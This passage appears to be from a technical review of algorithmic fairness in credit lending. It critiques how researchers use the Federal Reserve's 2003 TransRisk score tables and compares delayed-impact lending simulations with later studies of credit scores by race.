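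The first condition compares the groups' average scores, so it depends on the scale. Suppose the analyst replaces each score with the chance that someone with that score would be the top scorer. Everyone stays in the same order, because a higher score means a better chance. But under the second condition, the other group now has the higher average, so the first condition fails. The result is correct for the numbers that Khalili and colleagues used, but it might not hold for the same people's original TransRisk scores.

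Khalili and colleagues describe the scores as FICO scores from 350 to 850, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. But the public files contain ranks from 0 to 100, and the flat overall distribution suggests that they used those ranks. Their description could seriously mislead a reader. If 0.5 were a converted FICO score, it would represent a score of 600, and only 15% of Americans scored below that. As a rank, 0.5 represents the median person, whose FICO score was between 700 and 749.

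### Two kinds of interpolation

The ranks are not exact either. The Federal Reserve interpolated within each 5-point interval, so a person's place within an interval depends on their original score, not on how many people scored lower. If people were spread evenly, about 2% would be above 98, but only about 0.9% of the people in the four groups are. A few people probably had original scores far above the rest, which would leave the top of the last interval nearly empty.

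Interpolation may also have produced the equal steps in the repayment curves. In the values that Responsibly prints, the rate for black people rises by 0.43 or 0.44 points at every half-point from 0 to 2, as a straight line would after rounding. Straight-line interpolation between more widely spaced points would explain this, as would a smoothing method that fits short lines to the data. The Federal Reserve describes interpolation for the ranks but not for the default rates, so the cause is unconfirmed.

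The smoothing hardly changes a group's overall true positive rate, but it weakens tests of one common assumption. Many theoretical papers, including Khalili and colleagues', assume that the ratio of repayers' density to defaulters' density rises with the score. By Bayes' rule, this ratio at score r is

P(R = r | Y = 1, A) / P(R = r | Y = 0, A) = [s(r) / (1 − s(r))] × [(1 − π) / π],

where s(r) is the share of people at score r who repay and π is the group's base rate. Since π is the same at every score, the ratio rises exactly when the repayment curve does. A smoothed curve can rise steadily even if actual repayment dipped at some scores, so finding that the assumption holds in the tables is weak evidence that it held for the borrowers.

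### Synthetic borrowers

Some researchers create synthetic individuals from the tables by drawing a group, a score and an outcome at random for each one. This suits software that needs one row per person, but it adds no information. A sample of 100,000 synthetic people is smaller than the 174,047 people behind the tables, so it is a noisier version of the same data.

Drawing more synthetic people makes estimates look more precise than they are. Ten million synthetic people would include about a million black people, and a researcher who treated them as real would calculate a standard error of 0.05 percentage points for their repayment rate. The correct figure is about 0.35, because the data on black people come from only 18,274 real people. More draws reduce only the error from the random drawing, which a researcher could avoid altogether by using the tables directly.

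Researchers have to supply any further facts about the synthetic people themselves. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model people who can raise their scores by gaming the system or by becoming more creditworthy. Each action has a cost and raises the score by a random amount. They describe their tests on semi-synthetic data built from FICO statistics as "extensive empirical validation". The FICO tables give realistic score distributions and repayment rates for each group, but no information on what it costs to raise a score, how far people succeed or whether they try. The tests can therefore show what the model predicts for a population with these scores, but not whether real borrowers behave as it assumes.

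Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model assumes that an action has the same distribution of gains whatever a person's starting score. That may not hold if the scores are ranks, because a gain of 10 points then means overtaking a tenth of the population, which may take far more effort in some parts of the scale than in others.

### Other fairness data sets

Poor documentation is common in this field. For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to 2021 and documented more than 200 data sets. The three most popular were Adult (118 articles), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). Adult contains answers to a 1994 US census survey, and COMPAS contains the risk scores at the center of the dispute about criminal justice. Fabris and colleagues question whether any of the three is a suitable general benchmark, citing contrived prediction tasks,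 noisy data, severe coding mistakes and the age of the data.

Other work criticizes the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets in more detail. Ding and colleagues (2021) examined numerical oddities in Adult and built a new version. Bao and colleagues (2021) analyzed sources of bias in COMPAS. Many articles compare men with women in German Credit, although Grömping (2019) showed that the data do not reliably identify a person's sex.

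Fabris and colleagues distinguish data that lack documentation from data whose documentation does not reach the people who need it. The TransRisk tables mostly have the second problem. The Federal Reserve explained in 2007 that the scores are ranks and how it defined default, yet later papers treat the ranks as FICO scores. The tables also share some faults with the older data sets. They are more than twenty years old, and their outcome poorly matches the lending decision that researchers use them to study.

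The TransRisk tables contain real outcomes by race for a national sample, which very few sources do. These outcomes come from payment records, whereas COMPAS research relies on arrest records, which depend partly on where the police look. The tables also cover people across the whole range of scores instead of one bank's customers. For questions such as how much true positive rates differ between black and white people with credit scores under a common cut-off, they are better evidence than an invented population or a data set without race.

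## Simulations built on the data

The TransRisk tables give people's scores in June 2003 and their repayment record over the next 18 months. They do not show how a loan changed anybody's score, although a repaid loan can make the next one easier to get and a default can make it harder. Researchers who want to study such effects have used the tables as the starting point for simulations, and most of them follow the same recipe:

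1. Draw each group's starting scores from the tables.
2. Use the group's repayment curve to decide who repays.
3. Add a rule for how a score moves after repayment, default or refusal.
4. Run several lending policies on the same population and compare the results.

Only the first two steps are based on data. The researchers have to invent the rule in the third step, and much of what follows depends on that rule.

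### The outcome curve

Liu, Dean and colleagues, including Hardt, introduced this way of simulating lending with the data in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They asked whether fairness criteria leave a disadvantaged group better off after one round of lending, measured by the group's average credit score.

Suppose a borrower gains a points by repaying and loses b points by defaulting. If a share s(r) of people with score r repay, the expected change in score for someone who gets a loan is

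Δ(r) = a × s(r) − b × (1 − s(r)).

Liu and colleagues set a to 75 and b to 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above b/(a + b) = 150/225, or about 67%. This is the borrower's own break-even point, and it has the same form as the lender's. The expected change in the group's average score is

Δμ = Σ f(r) × τ(r) × Δ(r),

summed over all scores, where f(r) is the share of the group with score r and τ(r) is the chance that the lender accepts someone with that score. People the lender refuses contribute nothing, because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a score unchanged.

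The outcome curve plots Δμ against the share of the group that the lender accepts. The table gives Δμ for group 2 of the two-group example, assuming the 40 people with the lowest scores all have the same chance of repaying.

| Rule for group 2 | Share accepted | Repayers and defaulters accepted | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 15% | 14 and 1 | +9 |
| Original cut-off (maximum profit) | 35% | 30 and 5 | +15 |
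| Loose cut-off | 55% | 42 and 13 | +12 |
| Equal opportunity at 90% | 60% | 45 and 15 | +11 |
| Demographic parity at 80% | 80% | 47.5 and 32.5 | −13 |
| Accept everyone | 100% | 50 and 50 | −38 |

The curve rises while the lender adds people above the borrower's break-even point, then falls. In this example it crosses zero when the lender accepts about 69% of the group. Liu and colleagues call anything past that point "active harm", because the group's average score drops. They use "relative harm" for cases where the group does worse than it would under the lender's most profitable rule. Equal opportunity causes relative harm to group 2 but no active harm, and demographic parity causes both.

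A lender that seeks only to maximize profit never does active harm if it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to expect a gain in their credit scores. Liu and colleagues think this is usual, since a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. If the lender needs a repayment chance above 67% to break even, everyone it accepts can expect to gain points.

### The result for black borrowers

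Liu and colleagues simulated lending to the black and white groups from the TransRisk data, with scores on a scale from 300 to 850 and a separate repayment curve for each group. The black group made up 18% of the population and the white group 82%. They simulated two lenders. One loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. The other loses ten times as much and breaks even at 91%.

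With the first lender, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity and the maximum profit rule changed it by about the same amount, and neither caused active harm. With the more cautious lender, no rule caused active harm, because the lender made fewer loans to everyone and demographic parity no longer pushed the black acceptance rate past the point where the curve crosses zero.

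The harm from demographic parity comes partly from measuring default on any account. That measure gives black people a default rate of 65.9%, at which lending to all of them would change their average score by 0.341 × 75 − 0.659 × 150, or about −73 points. At the 10.5% rate for individual new accounts, the average borrower would instead gain about 51 points, though this is too optimistic for the whole group because lenders had already approved those borrowers.

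The simulation's 75-point gain and 150-point loss are also assumptions. If the 300–850 scale is a linear rescaling of the ranks, losing 150 points means falling 27 ranks. The Federal Reserve found that only 17% of people fell 10 or more ranks over the 18 months, while 28% of those with clear outcomes defaulted on some account. So many defaulters must have fallen far fewer than 27 ranks, in some cases because they were already near the bottom.

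### When equal opportunity helps and when it harms

Equal opportunity can move a group to almost any point on the outcome curve, depending on the groups' score distributions and relative sizes and on the lender's costs. Liu and colleagues work out three cases.

Equal opportunity helps when the lender refuses applicants who could expect to benefit from a loan and the disadvantaged group's share of the population is within a suitable range. The first lender in the simulation refuses applicants with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, although they could expect to gain credit score points from a loan. Equal opportunity can get some of them loans. The second lender refuses everyone with a chance of repaying up to 91%, which gives a fairness rule more scope to help.

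Equal opportunity harms the minority by accepting too many people when the minority is so small that the lender adjusts only the minority's cut-off, and matching the majority's true positive rate takes the lender past the point on the minority's curve where the average change in score becomes negative. In group 2, the curve crosses zero at a true positive rate of about 92%. A lender that accepted 95% of a large majority's repayers, and had to match that rate in group 2, would lower group 2's average score.

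Finally, equal opportunity can harm a group by making the lender accept too few of its members. In a hypothetical minority group of 100 people, only 20 would repay, but 19 of them have excellent scores. The lender accepts those 19 and one person who would default. In a majority group of 100, it accepts 60 of the 80 who would repay and five who would default. The minority group has a lower acceptance rate (20% against 65%) but a higher true positive rate (95% against 75%). To equalize the true positive rates, the lender would refuse minority applicants it used to accept. Demographic parity can't have this effect on a group that starts with the lower acceptance rate. Black borrowers in the TransRisk data don't face this problem under equal opportunity, because their true positive rate is the lower one under a common cut-off.

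Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always better for the disadvantaged group. If the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, then under a mild further condition equal opportunity raises the disadvantaged group's average score whenever demographic parity does. Outside such special cases, Liu and colleagues found examples in which demographic parity helps the group and equal opportunity harms it, as well as examples of the reverse.

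Errors in the score can also strengthen the case for a fairness rule. If a score underrates a group, the lender accepts too few of its members, and a rule that raises the acceptance rate is less likely to overshoot. The TransRisk data give this argument little support, because black people in the data defaulted more often than their scores predicted.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct alternative, in which the lender decides how much profit to give up and then chooses the cut-off that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score. For Group 2, the best cut-off would be the original one, and going further would reduce both the lender's profit and the group's average score. Although this approach doesn't involve a comparison with the majority, it requires a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower's score, which the TransRisk tables cannot provide.

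### When a refusal also costs points

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, keep the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 but take 50 points from everyone the lender refuses. A loan is then better for the borrower than a refusal if 75s − 150(1 − s) is above −50, which is true when the chance of repayment, s, is above 44%, down from 67%.

In the two-group example, group 2's average score would fall by about 18 points under the original cut-off, 9 under equal opportunity and 23 under demographic parity. Equal opportunity now does better than the maximum profit rule instead of worse, although the applicants and the lender are the same.

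Unlike Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a lender could have done better by giving fairness more weight. The lender chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for fairness, relative to its own losses, and finds the cut-offs that are best on today's data. The cut-offs change people's scores, and the same people then apply again. The researchers judge each set of cut-offs by the population it produces, and call a weight "dominated" if a higher one would have been better for both the lender and fairness.

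One simulation had 500,000 applicants, 12% of them black and 88% white, and a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. One version of fairness, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, minimizes the refusal rate of the worse-off group. With no weight on fairness, the score cut-off was about 655 for black applicants and 600 for white ones. Low weights on fairness were dominated for every gain from repayment that the researchers tried.

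| Points gained by repaying | Weights below this are dominated | Cut-off for black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants did not change. The lender benefits because a loan at the break-even point costs it nothing on average today and may make the borrower more likely to repay the next one. This lender breaks even at an 83% chance of repayment. For an applicant with exactly that chance, a gain of 75 points would raise it to 93%. If the applicant repays, the next loan earns an average of 0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 5 = 0.58 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore adds an average of 0.83 × 0.58, or about 0.48 times the profit on a repaid loan, in the second round.

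Two features of the set-up make this result easier to reach. The researchers count the lender's losses only in the second round, so the comparison leaves out what it loses in the first round by lowering the cut-off for black applicants from 655 to 580. They also assume that someone whose score rises becomes as likely to repay as people who already had the higher score. If repayment rates rise with score and repaying raises a borrower's score at all, this assumption implies that the lender benefits near the break-even point.

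The second version of fairness, which the researchers call egalitarian, minimizes the gap between the groups' refusal rates, as demographic parity does. The lender can also narrow this gap by refusing more white applicants, and when it gave fairness a weight of about 0.4, it raised their cut-off to 700. White applicants are the large majority, so the lender's losses on them outweighed its gains on black applicants. It did best in the second round when it gave fairness no weight.

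Neither version is equal opportunity, but Valdrighi and colleagues extend their theory to a measure close to it, which counts only refusals of people who would repay as harm to the group. The theorem holds for that measure as long as a refusal lowers scores by no more than a default does. Otherwise the lender can improve its measured fairness by refusing more people, because some of them become less able to repay and no longer count as wrongly refused.

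A similar problem can affect accuracy. In one run, repaying left a score unchanged, defaulting lowered it by 150 points, and the lender aimed to maximize correct decisions. As it lent to more black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, but its accuracy in the second round rose because more of them had defaulted, which made more of its later refusals correct. A lender that aimed for profit instead gained nothing from this.

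The proofs also require the chance of repayment to rise with every increase in the score. The TransRisk curves violate this condition, as would any curve with even a flat stretch. The researchers left the curves unchanged to test whether the results would still hold, and found that low weights were still dominated.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

In the simulations described so far, the lender knows every group's repayment curve. In Valdrighi and colleagues' 2026 study of selective labels, it does not. Their lender can learn about repayment only from the loans it makes, and it has to keep the gap in true positive rates between groups within 5 percentage points.

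One simulation sorts the TransRisk scores into ten classes and makes the black and white groups equal in size. A borrower moves up one class after repaying and down one after defaulting, and stays in the same class if refused a loan. The lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. It learns its policy by reinforcement learning, which tries out decisions and reinforces those that bring higher rewards. The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps and then ran it ten times.

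| Method | Average gap in true positive rates | Lender's funds, from a start of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three standard fairness methods | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| One of the three, given every true outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| The researchers' own method | 3 points | 1,246 |

The standard methods failed because they measured the gap only among accepted applicants, where it is always zero. They therefore behaved like the lender with no fairness rule.

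The researchers' own method predicts the outcomes of refused applicants. It gives the most weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones, and it makes some risky loans to get enough of these people. In theory, the method requires every applicant to have some chance of a loan. A variant that gave the least promising applicants no chance still kept the gap to 5 points and ended with 1,326.

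The lender with no fairness rule earned 625, and the one using the new method earned 246, about 60% less. In the 2016 case study, equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2%. The two reductions are hard to compare, because the simulated lender pays to gather information and its black and white groups are the same size, while the case study's black group was about a seventh the size of its white group.

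### Borrowers who respond to the cut-off

In all these simulations, scores change only after the lender has decided, whereas Alhanouti and Naghizadeh let people act before the decision. The lender announces its cut-offs, and each person then chooses to do nothing, game the score, or improve. Gaming and improving both raise the score, but only improving turns the person into someone who will repay.

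In the model, a person games only if doing so raises their chance of a loan by more than 20 percentage points, and improves only if doing so raises it by more than 30. On a score scale from 0 to 1, gaming adds between 0.07 and 0.45. Improving adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for people who would otherwise default, and slightly more for those who would repay anyway.

With these numbers, people within about 0.12 of the cut-off prefer to game, because the easier action is almost sure to be enough. People between about 0.12 and 0.71 below the cut-off prefer to improve. If the cut-off is 0.5, everyone who scores less than about 0.38 improves. If a fairness rule lowers it to 0.3, only those below about 0.18 do.

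In the simulation, a lender that ignored people's responses lowered the cut-off for black applicants to satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity, and fewer black applicants improved than with no fairness rule. The lender also missed its target, because the true positive rates were equal on the old scores but unequal once people had responded.

A lender that anticipated the responses set higher cut-offs and could satisfy either criterion with only small changes to them. Nearly everyone in every group ended up able to repay. When Alhanouti and Naghizadeh raised the cost of improving to 0.9, so that people only gamed, the lender had to change its cut-offs much more to satisfy either criterion, and more black applicants who would default got loans by gaming.

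The near-universal improvement comes from the assumed gains, not from the TransRisk tables. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that real improvement, such as paying on time, adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, and say that tricks such as paying to be listed on a stranger's account add 7 to 45. Their simulation sets these gains at 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.07 to 0.45 of the entire scale. On a scale from 300 to 850, a gain of 45 to 85 points is only 0.08 to 0.15, so the simulated gains are more than five times too large. With realistic gains, most people far below the cut-off would have no reason to try.

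In this study's processed data, the repayment rates are 33.8% for black people, 57.0% for Hispanic people, 76.0% for white people and 80.5% for Asian people. All four are 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points below the Federal Reserve's published rates. These gaps are weak evidence that the public score distributions include people with mixed payment records, because smoothing could also explain differences this small.

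### When places are few

The lenders in these simulations can make as many loans as they like. When the number of people who can be selected is limited, as with an employer that has a few vacancies or a fund that has a few grants, equal opportunity may do little for a small group with a low base rate.

Suppose such an institution considers the black and white people in the TransRisk tables in random order and accepts the first who clear their group's cut-off. Its score is perfect, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The tables contain about 103,070 white repayers and 6,231 black repayers, so each place has a 5.7% chance of going to a black person, although black people are 12% of the two groups. With ten places, the chance that all ten go to white people is about 56%, compared with 28% if the institution chose by lottery from everyone.

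An imperfect score would raise the black share somewhat, because black people make up a larger proportion of defaulters than of repayers. This calculation requires no assumption about how scores change. Repayers in every group have the same chance of selection, as the criterion requires, but the final list still often includes no black people.

### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies use the same kind of rule for moving scores, so their assumptions can go side by side.

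| | Repaying, defaulting, being refused | A loan helps the borrower above | Lender breaks even at | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +75, −150, 0 points | 67% | 80% or 91% | 18% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, selective labels | +1, −1, 0 classes | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, delayed costs | +75, −150, −50 points | 44% | 83% | 12% |

The differences in the borrower column explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues, who warn that generous lending can hurt a group, assume the highest threshold for a loan to benefit a borrower. In the delayed-cost study, the threshold is lowest and lending more to black applicants looks best. All three studies take their repayment curves from the same tables, so the thresholds differ entirely because of the assumed movements.

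The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues judge a rule by the group's average score, while the delayed-cost study measures refusals and the lender's losses. A lower cut-off could reduce both refusals and losses and still lower the average score. The studies also use different fairness rules: Liu and colleagues impose exact demographic parity, while the benefits in the delayed-cost study come from a rule that never makes the lender stricter with white applicants.

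The simulations differ most fundamentally in whether a higher score makes a person more likely to repay. In both studies by Valdrighi and colleagues, it always does. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's, it depends on how the person raised the score, and gaming has no effect on repayment. Liu and colleagues can leave the question open because they stop after one round. The repayment curve is not enough to settle it, because the curve shows repayment rates for different people with different scores, not for one person whose score has changed.

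To choose between these assumptions, researchers would need the scores of similar people before and after some of them received a loan. The Federal Reserve had its sample's scores for June 2003 and December 2004, but the public tables contain only the June 2003 scores.

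## Tests on other credit records

The TransRisk tables cover one score and 18 months of repayment. To test whether the same pattern appears in later years, researchers need newer credit files and a separate source of data on race, because credit files still do not record it. Some economists have linked the files to government records, as the Federal Reserve did. Others infer race and income from names, addresses and commercial data.

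### Credit files linked to the census

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the Federal Reserve's study. It links a credit bureau's files to census answers and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. One sample is meant to cover everyone with a Social Security number born between 1978 and 1985, and another is a random 1% of people of all ages. The credit files were taken every four years from June 2004 to June 2020. Each includes VantageScore 4.0, which ranges from 300 to 850 and is a successor to one of the scores in the 2007 report.

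Race comes from people's own answers to the census or a large census survey, so no model had to assign the Hispanic and Asian labels. Parents' income comes from tax returns filed when the person was a teenager. The outcome is whether someone fell at least 90 days behind on any account, including bills sent to a collection agency, in the next four years.

In 2020, the average score was 746 for Asian people, 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for black people, the same order as in 2003. The score gap between black and white people at age 40 hardly changed, from 91 points in 2004 to 94 in 2020.

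Black people still defaulted more often than others with the same score. Among people born between 1978 and 1985 with a score of 650 in 2016, 61% of black people had a serious delinquency by 2020, compared with 52% of Hispanic people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. TransRisk's errors put the groups in the same order. The 14-point gap between black and white people is about twice the 6.6-point gap in TransRisk's average errors, but that doesn't show that scores have become less accurate, because the 14-point gap is for one score near the middle of the scale and covers four years. The 6.6-point gap covers 18 months and is an average over the whole scale, including scores at which almost everyone or almost no one defaults.

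The gap also appears among people with no late payments on file in 2016. Bakker and colleagues built their own predictions from the credit files and found a similar pattern, so the cause is probably the information in the files rather than VantageScore's formula. They estimate that a score using the predictive information in race would widen the average gap between black and white people from 100 points to about 130.

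VantageScore's developers had reported in 2022 that the score showed no such bias. They had no data on individuals' race and used the racial makeup of ZIP codes instead. Bakker and colleagues got the same result with ZIP codes, but when they used individuals' race, they again found a gap in default at equal scores. The ZIP code method can miss this gap even though it measures the gap in scores well. Median scores in ZIP codes where more than 60% of residents belong to one group came within 6 points of the true medians for black, Hispanic and white people.

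### Scores of people who repaid

Comparing the earlier scores of people who later repaid equally well is closer to equal opportunity. The first three rows below come from Bakker and colleagues' figures for people born between 1978 and 1985. The last three are estimates derived from those figures.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in 2016, everyone | 578 | 635 | 681 | 721 |
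| Average score, no serious delinquency by 2020 | 660 | 699 | 735 | 752 |
| Average score, serious delinquency by 2020 | 552 | 582 | 591 | 617 |
| Share with no serious delinquency | 24% | 45% | 62% | 77% |
| True positive rate, averaged over all cut-offs | 65% | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| False positive rate, averaged over all cut-offs | 46% | 51% | 53% | 58% |

Black people who avoided serious credit problems had started with scores averaging 75 points below those of white people who did the same. Averaged over every possible shared cut-off, this gap makes the true positive rate about 14 percentage points lower for black people than for white people. The scale has 550 one-point steps between 300 and 850. A person with a score of 735 clears 435 of them, or 79%, and a person with 660 clears 360, or 65%. The gap in true positive rates is probably larger at the cut-offs lenders use, because near the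 ends of the scale almost everybody or almost nobody is accepted.

The averages also give the base rates. The overall average for black people is 26 points above the average for defaulters, and the averages for defaulters and repayers are 108 points apart, so about 26/108, or 24%, repaid. The same calculation gives 62% for white people, a gap of 38 percentage points. In the Federal Reserve's data the gap was 43 percentage points, or 36 if people with mixed records count as repayers, as they do here. Overall default rates are higher than in 2003, at least partly because the period is longer and the people are younger.

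One of the study's further checks, on people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, is hard to trust as printed. It reports an average score of 551 for the white people in this group, 40 points lower than the average for white people who became seriously delinquent.

As the impossibility results imply, the gap in default at equal scores and the gap in scores at equal repayment can exist at once.

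The new data also include wealth and better measures of income, which the Federal Reserve lacked. Income explains about 15% of the gap in repayment between black and white people in young adulthood, and more detailed income histories explain at most 19%. Adding wealth raises the share to 33%, though in a much smaller sample of about 7,200 people. In a separate calculation, differences in parents' credit scores account for 37% of the gap. None of these figures is enough by itself to establish a cause, but they make it unlikely that income alone explains the pattern in the 2003 tables.

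Many of the unpaid debts are bills rather than loans. At age 30, 36% of black people had recent non-medical debts in collection, mostly for utilities such as phone and electricity. By comparison, 15% were seriously late on a credit card and 10% on a car loan. Only the car loan figure is directly relevant to a car loan decision, so the any-account outcome has the same weakness as in 2003.

### How well scores rank mortgage applicants

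The 2016 case study found that TransRisk separated repayers from defaulters best among white people. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested a later score, VantageScore 3.0, on people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They linked TransUnion files to property records and a marketing database, inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and combined all minorities into one group. They classified applicants as low-income if the credit bureau's estimate of their income was in the bottom quarter.

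The outcome was a delinquency of at least 90 days on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of the application. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the score ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter, was 7% lower for minority applicants (0.805) than for others (0.863). It was 9% lower for low-income applicants (0.787) than for the rest (0.868).

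A curve can be lower because the score contains more error or because people have similar risks, which makes them harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson use a model of lending to estimate the spread of true risk and the error in the score separately. They estimate that the standard deviation of the error is 2.2 times higher for minority applicants. The estimate depends on both risk and error following bell curves.

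To look for a way to fix the problem, Blattner and Nelson trained new models on 219 variables from the credit files of about 365,000 applicants. Some of the models treated the groups separately or gave them equal weight.

| Area under the ROC curve, test sample | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 alone | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
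| New model, everyone together | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| New model, separate for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| New model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

The new models predicted better for everyone, but the gaps between groups barely narrowed. Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference, so the ban on using race in scoring is probably not why scores are less accurate for minorities.

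Blattner and Nelson trace about half of the gap to the contents of the credit files. The area under the curve was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a past serious default, which makes the next default harder to predict. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, and adding payday loan records did not reduce it. More volatile incomes could be the reason, but the evidence is only suggestive.

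In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for both groups cuts the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra minority applicants approved would be people whom it was inefficient to refuse. This supports the premise behind Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument, that poor prediction leads lenders to refuse good borrowers. It also suggests that a lender could not solve the problem just by building a better model from the same files.

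Random error in a score can also produce the gap in default at equal scores. Suppose repayment chances average 60% in one group and 80% in another, and the score measures each person's chance with a random error about as large as the real differences within each group. The best estimate for an individual is then roughly halfway between their measured chance and their group's average. If two people, one from each group, both measure 70%, their expected chances are about 65% and 75%. People with the same score therefore repay at different rates, even though the error favors neither group. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show the same effect. This explanation fits Bakker and colleagues' finding that the gap is largest for people in their early to mid twenties, whose credit files are short, although the gap never closes at later ages.

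### Better models and separate cut-offs

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own machine learning model of default. They found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. This matters for the TransRisk data because half of the black people in that data have scores in roughly the bottom fifth. The new model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and raised their standing. They attribute this to the model's better handling of poor-quality data.

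This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's table, in which minority applicants also gained from a better model while the gap remained. It is less clear whether better prediction would raise minority scores on average. Bakker and colleagues cite a study of mortgage applications by Andreas Fuster and colleagues in which adding more account information would widen the gap between black and white applicants. More accurate scoring helps repayers whom the old score underrated but lowers the scores of people it overrated.

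In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tested equal opportunity's remedy by setting separate cut-offs for people in lower-income neighborhoods and people elsewhere. This substantially reduced the gap in true positive rates but classified more defaulters as good risks. The trade-off improved when they combined separate cut-offs with a more sophisticated model. They grouped people by neighborhood income, so the result may not carry over to cut-offs by race.

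### When a gap is larger than chance

Sampling error hardly matters with millions of credit files, but a lender with a few hundred loans needs a way to tell whether a gap between groups is real or due to chance. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin turn fairness criteria into hypotheses that a lender or regulator can test, and then look for the variables responsible when a model fails.

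For equal opportunity, the simplest such test is a chi-squared test on repayers alone. If a lender accepts a repayers and refuses b in one group, and accepts c and refuses d in the other, the statistic is

N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

where N is the total number of repayers. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. In the two-group example, with 72 of 80 repayers accepted in one group and 30 of 50 in the other, the statistic is 16.4, so chance is a poor explanation. If each group had only 10 repayers, and the lender accepted 9 and 6 of them, the same 30-point gap would give 2.4.

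Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of fairness in a small sample. In a very large sample, a difference too small to matter much can cause a failure. With a million repayers in each group, rates of 80.0% and 80.2% would easily fail, though the difference would affect only one repayer in 500. Hurlin and colleagues illustrate their method by comparing men and women in the German Credit data. These data cover only 1,000 borrowers and do not record sex reliably, so the example is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of discrimination.

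### Applicants who were refused

Bakker and colleagues avoid missing outcomes as the Federal Reserve did, by studying everyone with a credit file and counting trouble with any debt. They acknowledge that this shows what a lender would experience only if people default on a new loan exactly when they default on an existing one, and if the lender uses only the score. The first condition may not hold, since someone might keep paying a mortgage while falling behind on a credit card.

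Blattner and Nelson study applicants, so they need outcomes for people who never got the mortgage. They use two methods:

- They check how refused applicants handled other loans, which more than 90% of all applicants had.
- They use the timing of government examinations of banks' lending in their communities. Banks approve more mortgages just before an examination, and the default rate of the extra borrowers shows how risky applicants near the cut-off are. The lending model then extends this estimate to people further below it.

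Blattner and Nelson could check the first method on approved applicants. In this group, trouble with other debts was informative about mortgage default but far from equivalent to it. Of the applicants who fell 90 days behind on another loan, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, but they made up only 35% of everyone who fell behind on the mortgage.

Credit files don't record refusals either, so Blattner and Nelson treat an application as refused if no new mortgage appears within three quarters. By this rule, about 27 million of 48 million applications count as refused, probably including many from people who changed their minds or lost the house to another buyer.

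When Blattner and Nelson limited the test to approved mortgages and used borrowers' self-reported race, the accuracy gap for minorities fell from 7% to 3%. They think approval narrows the gap because lenders have already screened out many of the hardest cases. But they also changed the measure of race, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Mortgage borrowers also differ from the general population. In Bakker and colleagues' data, the median scores of black and white people are 139 points apart, but only 79 points apart among people who had a mortgage in 2012 and none in 2008. A simulation that treats everybody in the TransRisk tables as an applicant could therefore greatly overstate the gap that a mortgage lender would see. Even so, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found in confidential application data that minority applicants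 tended to have significantly lower scores and more debt relative to their assets or income. They were also less likely to get approval from government underwriting software that does not use race.

### What has held since 2003

The newer records confirm the order of the four groups' scores and repayment rates, and that black people who go on to repay have lower scores. They also confirm that black people default more often than white people with the same score, at least among everyone with a credit file. The evidence on mortgages is mixed. Bakker and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found higher mortgage delinquency among black borrowers with similar scores, but also a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's study that found no such difference among applicants. This may be because loan officers use other information to screen out some of the additional risk.

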